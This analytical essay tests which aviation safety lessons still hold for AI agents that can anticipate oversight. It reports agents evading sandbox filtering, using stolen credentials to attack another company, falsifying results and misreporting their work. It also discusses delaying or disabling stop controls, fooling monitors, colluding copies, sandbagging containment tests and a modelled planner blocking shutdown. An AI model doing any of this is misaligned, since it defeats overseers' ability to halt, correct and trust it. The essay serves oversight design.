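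Evaluation awareness complicates all of the experiments, and it can make a model look worse as well as better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini's output often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle and that getting past it might be the real challenge. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how likely the records in their study were to come from an evaluation. The average scores were about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave separate records from real use. This makes the SWE-chat results more credible as a guide to ordinary work, though it does not show whether the agents themselves believed they were being evaluated.

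*ShutdownMod* also cannot detect resistance that occurs before the shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The test covers goals in a model's instructions but not goals it acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues suggest looking for earlier resistance by letting agents influence whether and when a request comes. Researchers could then vary how likely the overseer is to step in, and see whether the agent behaves more like the planner or the trim law.

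## Which cockpit lessons hold for strategic agents

Aviation developed its safety practices around machines that could not anticipate them. Some AI agents have already predicted how a scorer would respond and falsified records to mislead it. Before applying a cockpit lesson to such agents, we should therefore ask whether it would still work if the machine could foresee it and act against it. Lessons about human and institutional weaknesses hold up best, because those weaknesses remain whatever the machine does.

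### Attention, skill and compulsory fixes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is about people who supervise automatic systems in factories and cockpits. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) applies its argument to AI. Supervisors spend most of their time monitoring, which people do badly. In one classic study, even highly motivated people could not keep looking out for rare events for much more than half an hour. When something goes wrong, supervisors have to take over without having followed what led up to it. Their skills also fade while the machine does the work, which is why airlines have pilots practise handling faults in simulators.

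Sellen and Horvitz give the example of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Drivers have a milder version of this problem and can respond more slowly to hazards when adaptive cruise control is on.

There is less evidence about people who supervise AI. Sellen and Horvitz report that these supervisors tend to favour its output and fail to question it, but say that researchers understand very little about what happens to people's skills when they hand over parts of their work to AI.

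An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a clear case of people taking over badly from automation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to query an outside chatbot. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. By comparison, the second Qantas crew to face a faulty data unit switched it off in 28 seconds, because Airbus had given them a procedure.

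Lapses in a supervisor's attention matter more when the agent is strategic, since it could wait for one. Drills and clear procedures would still help, because they do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Organisations also put off known fixes, as China Airlines did with the A300's software. Aircraft near busy US airports must broadcast their position but need not carry equipment to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB has recommended these receivers since 2008, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy telling senators that the accident would not have occurred if a bill requiring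 the equipment had been law.

The Senate had passed that bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House, where committee leaders preferred their own bill, which left more to the FAA. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NTSB was still pressing Congress to reconcile the two bills in late July 2026.

An AI agent has little influence over whether the law requires its developer to install a safeguard, so this lesson also holds. Two congressmen have proposed such a law for AI. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

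Rules for AI would probably need revising more often than airworthiness orders, because a safeguard that contains one model may not contain the next. A law that requires a working way to halt the AI, tested again for every new model, would last longer than one that lists particular fixes.

### Stop controls out of the agent's reach

A stop control works on a strategic agent only if the agent can neither disable it nor keep people from using it. OpenAI has tried to meet this condition since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated computers, training without live internet access and monitoring. The company also has a central halt system, Control Room, which cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

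1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated and the engine refuses its requests.

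The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of authorisations that helps the system handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it is working again.

OpenAI put the halt control in the engines because researchers write the code for each job themselves and change it often. An agent might also be able to alter the code of its own job. But the agent cannot produce any output without an engine, so the halt does not depend on the agent or on the job's code.

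An agent does not need to break the switch if it can delay the order to use it. Diario TI notes that the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, and that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to get from an alert to an order. In the Hugging Face attack, agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that average rate, agents could take about three more actions during a delay of 35 seconds and more than 700 during a delay of two and a half hours, as in September.

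The monitors that trigger a halt must therefore also be out of the agent's reach. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. That protection lasts only while models write their plans where a monitor can read them.

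Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into the hardware. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he objects that current safety software assumes people can still shut off the machines it runs on. A hardware switch would be harder for an agent to reach, but it would not stop a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers. OpenAI continually searches its own infrastructure for engines that bypass Control Room, but that search would also miss a copy running elsewhere.

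### What a halt leaves behind

Pilots who disconnect an autopilot need an aircraft they can still fly, which the pilots at Nagoya no longer had. Someone who halts an AI agent also has to deal with whatever it leaves behind. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's underlying process may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model output. If an agent had already started a program to delete old files, that program could presumably continue without it.

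Stopping an agent partway through a task can do harm, even if it stops completely. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 patient records to a new database. If it deletes all the old records before writing the new ones, stopping it after it has written 600 leaves 400 patients without a record. If it copies all 1,000, checks the copies and deletes the originals last, every patient has at least one record no matter when it is stopped.

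Engineers can build the safer order of steps into an ordinary program. A strategic agent might choose the dangerous order because it makes a halt more harmful, and an overseer who knows that stopping the agent could lose 400 records may let it finish. The lesson therefore holds only if people can restore a safe state without the agent's help, for instance from a backup that it cannot delete.

What counts as safe also depends on the use. Refusing all requests when Control Room fails is sensible for research, where the main harm is lost time. It could be disastrous for an agent balancing a power grid, unless something else was ready to take over.

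### Displays and authority

A selector switch in a cockpit shows what the pilot selected, which may not be what the autopilot is doing. An AI agent's description of its own work is similarly unreliable. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A display that a strategic agent cannot falsify has to use records from other systems, such as logs of the commands the agent issued, the files it changed and the addresses it contacted.

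Those records show what an agent did but seldom why. To find out why, developers read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. But the agent writes this text itself, and training can make it a less accurate account of the agent's reasons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training. Overseers can therefore have a trustworthy display of an agent's actions, but should treat any display of its intentions as provisional.

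Unlike an autopilot, an AI agent can check a signature before it obeys, but it may also get hold of the credentials that prove authority. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as quoted on LessWrong, describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. An agent with an operator's key could approve its own requests. It might also get a genuine signature by persuading the operator to approve them.

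Restarting an agent should require stronger proof than stopping it, because a mistaken restart may return control to an attacker or to the agent, while a mistaken halt usually just wastes time. A company could let any employee halt a research job but require two verified people to restart it. That rule is safe only for work that can stop at any moment without causing damage.

### How the NTSB investigates, and what AI investigators lack

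People can improve stop controls and displays only if they find out why the old ones failed. In US aviation this is the job of the NTSB, which dates from 1967 and is independent of the FAA. Its five members serve five-year terms, and the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, as the NTSB (2024) explains. A major investigation goes roughly like this:

1. Investigators collect the evidence. A summary of the statutes by PolicyRisk lists powers to test wreckage, read the flight recorders and impound evidence.
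2. Outside organisations with relevant expertise join as "parties". According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, they may not send lawyers. They check the factual reports, which go into a public file.
3. NTSB staff analyse the facts and write a draft. The parties may propose findings but take no part in this stage.
4. The members vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations, often in public.

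The manufacturer usually knows the aircraft best, so this arrangement uses its knowledge but gives it no part in the conclusions. The NTSB's analysis and its finding of probable cause are also inadmissible in court, which keeps investigations focused on safety. In 2025 the NTSB adopted 1,436 reports and issued 131 new recommendations across all kinds of transport, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Government agencies have 90 days to respond to a recommendation. But the NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to act, as Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* points out. The dispute over position receivers shows how long a recommendation can go unimplemented.

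METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, wants something similar for AI agents. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR published 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments or gained extra permissions, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information. A count of incidents does not show how common such behaviour is, but these 44 do show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case.

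After that attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. It wants investigators to establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether copies colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. It then wants them to look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

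METR's inquiry into the attack fell well short of this. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its inquiry focused on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators could not run the internal model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

LessWrong commenters on the *Brief independent investigation* complained that OpenAI could also redact the text. One asked for "NTSB-level access" and said the inquiry was not independent in any sense. That claim is too strong, since METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when their data was insufficient. Even so, OpenAI set the limits of an inquiry into its own models, while an airline cannot set the limits of an NTSB investigation.

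Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose letting it compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, the body would open an investigation only after defined triggers and limit it to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

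Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill for a five-member board along these lines. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, publish its findings, and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. AI companies largely investigate their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Because the board would deal with cybersecurity, its remit might not cover an agent that ignored a stop order or faked its results without breaking into anything. A separate proposal, described in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, would require developers to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department.

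Legal powers would not stop an AI agent from editing its logs, a problem the NTSB does not have with flight recorders. Investigation works for strategic agents only if the agent under investigation cannot write the record. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them. This prevents later tampering, but an agent can still write something misleading in the original transcript, so investigators also need records that the agent had no part in making, such as logs of network traffic.

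To work out what information investigators would need, Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes in understanding or deciding. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of the Hugging Face attack mention at least two of these. The context included a set of hacking tasks in which, by METR's estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be hacked in the intended way. The agents also seem to have assumed, perhaps wrongly, that OpenAI's scorer would penalise answers obtained by another route. METR's remit did not cover the system factor, which is whatever in the agents' training led them to respond by attacking another company.

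Investigators also have to read the record, and METR relied on AI for this. It used tokens worth about $400,000 to analyse the transcripts, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One of these AI readers did not make clear that the change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying, but an investigator who depends on such a reader cannot easily rule it out.

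Publication can also work against investigators. Only people read aviation accident reports, but a published account of how monitors caught an AI agent may end up in its successors' training data. The confidentiality that Arnold and Llerena propose might help prevent this as well as protect trade secrets.

### Redundancy among copies

Aircraft designers duplicate important parts because separate parts seldom fail together. Suppose that each of two monitors misses one violation in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share. The shared weakness alone lets through 10 violations in 10,000, and unrelated misses that happen to coincide add almost one more:

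0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

Together, the two monitors miss about 11 times as many cases as they would if their misses were independent. Adding more monitors barely helps, because the shared weakness would still let through 10 in 10,000 cases. If the monitors are copies of one model looking at the same evidence, they may share nearly all their misses, and two would be little better than one.

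Cooperation between copies would be worse still, because one copy might notice another's violation and let it pass. Arnold and Llerena, citing METR, write that hundreds of agents coordinated in the Hugging Face attack. An agent could also predict fairly well what its copies would accept.

Copies do not always cooperate, though. Readers of METR's account noticed one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had uploaded a malicious dataset itself. Nobody yet knows how often a copy would object.

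Redundancy is more useful when the checks differ in kind. A person, a conventional program and a model from another developer are less likely to share a weakness than three copies of the same model. OpenAI's layers differ in this way, which should help, but a strategic agent could wait until several were weak at once. OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those models were strategic, they might hold back, so their failure to escape would be weak evidence that the containment works.

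### Knowing each other's intent

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, made it a principle of human-centred automation that people and machines should each know the other's intent. The Nagoya crash supports this, because the crew misunderstood the autopilot and the autopilot had no information about what they wanted. Sellen and Horvitz similarly write that AI systems should work with users towards a "mutual understanding" of the users' intentions, goals and capabilities.

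Knowing what its overseer intends can give a strategic agent a reason to resist. Suppose that blocking the stop button lowers the planner's score by 4 instead of 1, and that the other numbers stay the same. If the planner cannot tell which runs its overseer will stop, it leaves the button alone, because that yields 6 and blocking yields 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5.

Now suppose that the planner has the same goal as before but learns in advance which runs she intends to stop. In those runs, leaving the button alone yields nothing. Blocking it works three times in four, since it cuts stops from 40 per cent of runs to 10, so it yields 0.75 × 10 − 4 = 3.5 on average. The planner therefore blocks the button in exactly the runs where she needs it and appears obedient in the other 60 per cent.

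The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, shared its overseer's aim and so had reason to defer to her. Mutual knowledge of intent is therefore good when the agent and overseer share an aim but dangerous when they don't, and the overseer may be unable to tell whether they do. She can reduce the danger, but only partly, by telling the agent the task's purpose and limits but not when or how she will check its work. A capable agent might still work out her habits from what it reads.

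Sellen and Horvitz also suggest that AI should sometimes monitor people, as a spellchecker does, instead of people monitoring AI. This would relieve people of monitoring, which they do badly. It would also show a strategic agent when its overseer was not paying attention.

The table gives the assumption behind each lesson and the verdict for strategic agents.

| Lesson | What it assumes | Verdict |
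|---|---|---|
| People who only monitor lose attention and skill | The supervisors are human | Holds, and matters more if the agent can wait for a lapse |
| Known fixes must be compulsory | Companies put off fixes that cost them money or time | Holds, with new tests for each new model |
| Operators need a stop control | The agent cannot reach the control or the monitors that trigger it | Holds on that condition |
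| Stopping must leave a safe state | People can restore that state without the agent's help | Holds on that condition |
| Operators must see what the system is doing | The display does not rest on the agent's own word | Holds for actions, only weakly for intentions |
| The machine obeys whoever holds the controls | Authority can be verified, and the agent cannot obtain the credentials | Holds on that condition |
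| Independent experts investigate accidents | The system under investigation cannot write the record | Holds on that condition, and needs readers the agent cannot influence |
| Duplicate parts protect against failure | Faults are independent | Fails for copies of one model, and reverses if they cooperate |
| Machine and operator should each know the other's intent | Both want the same outcome | Reverses if their aims conflict |
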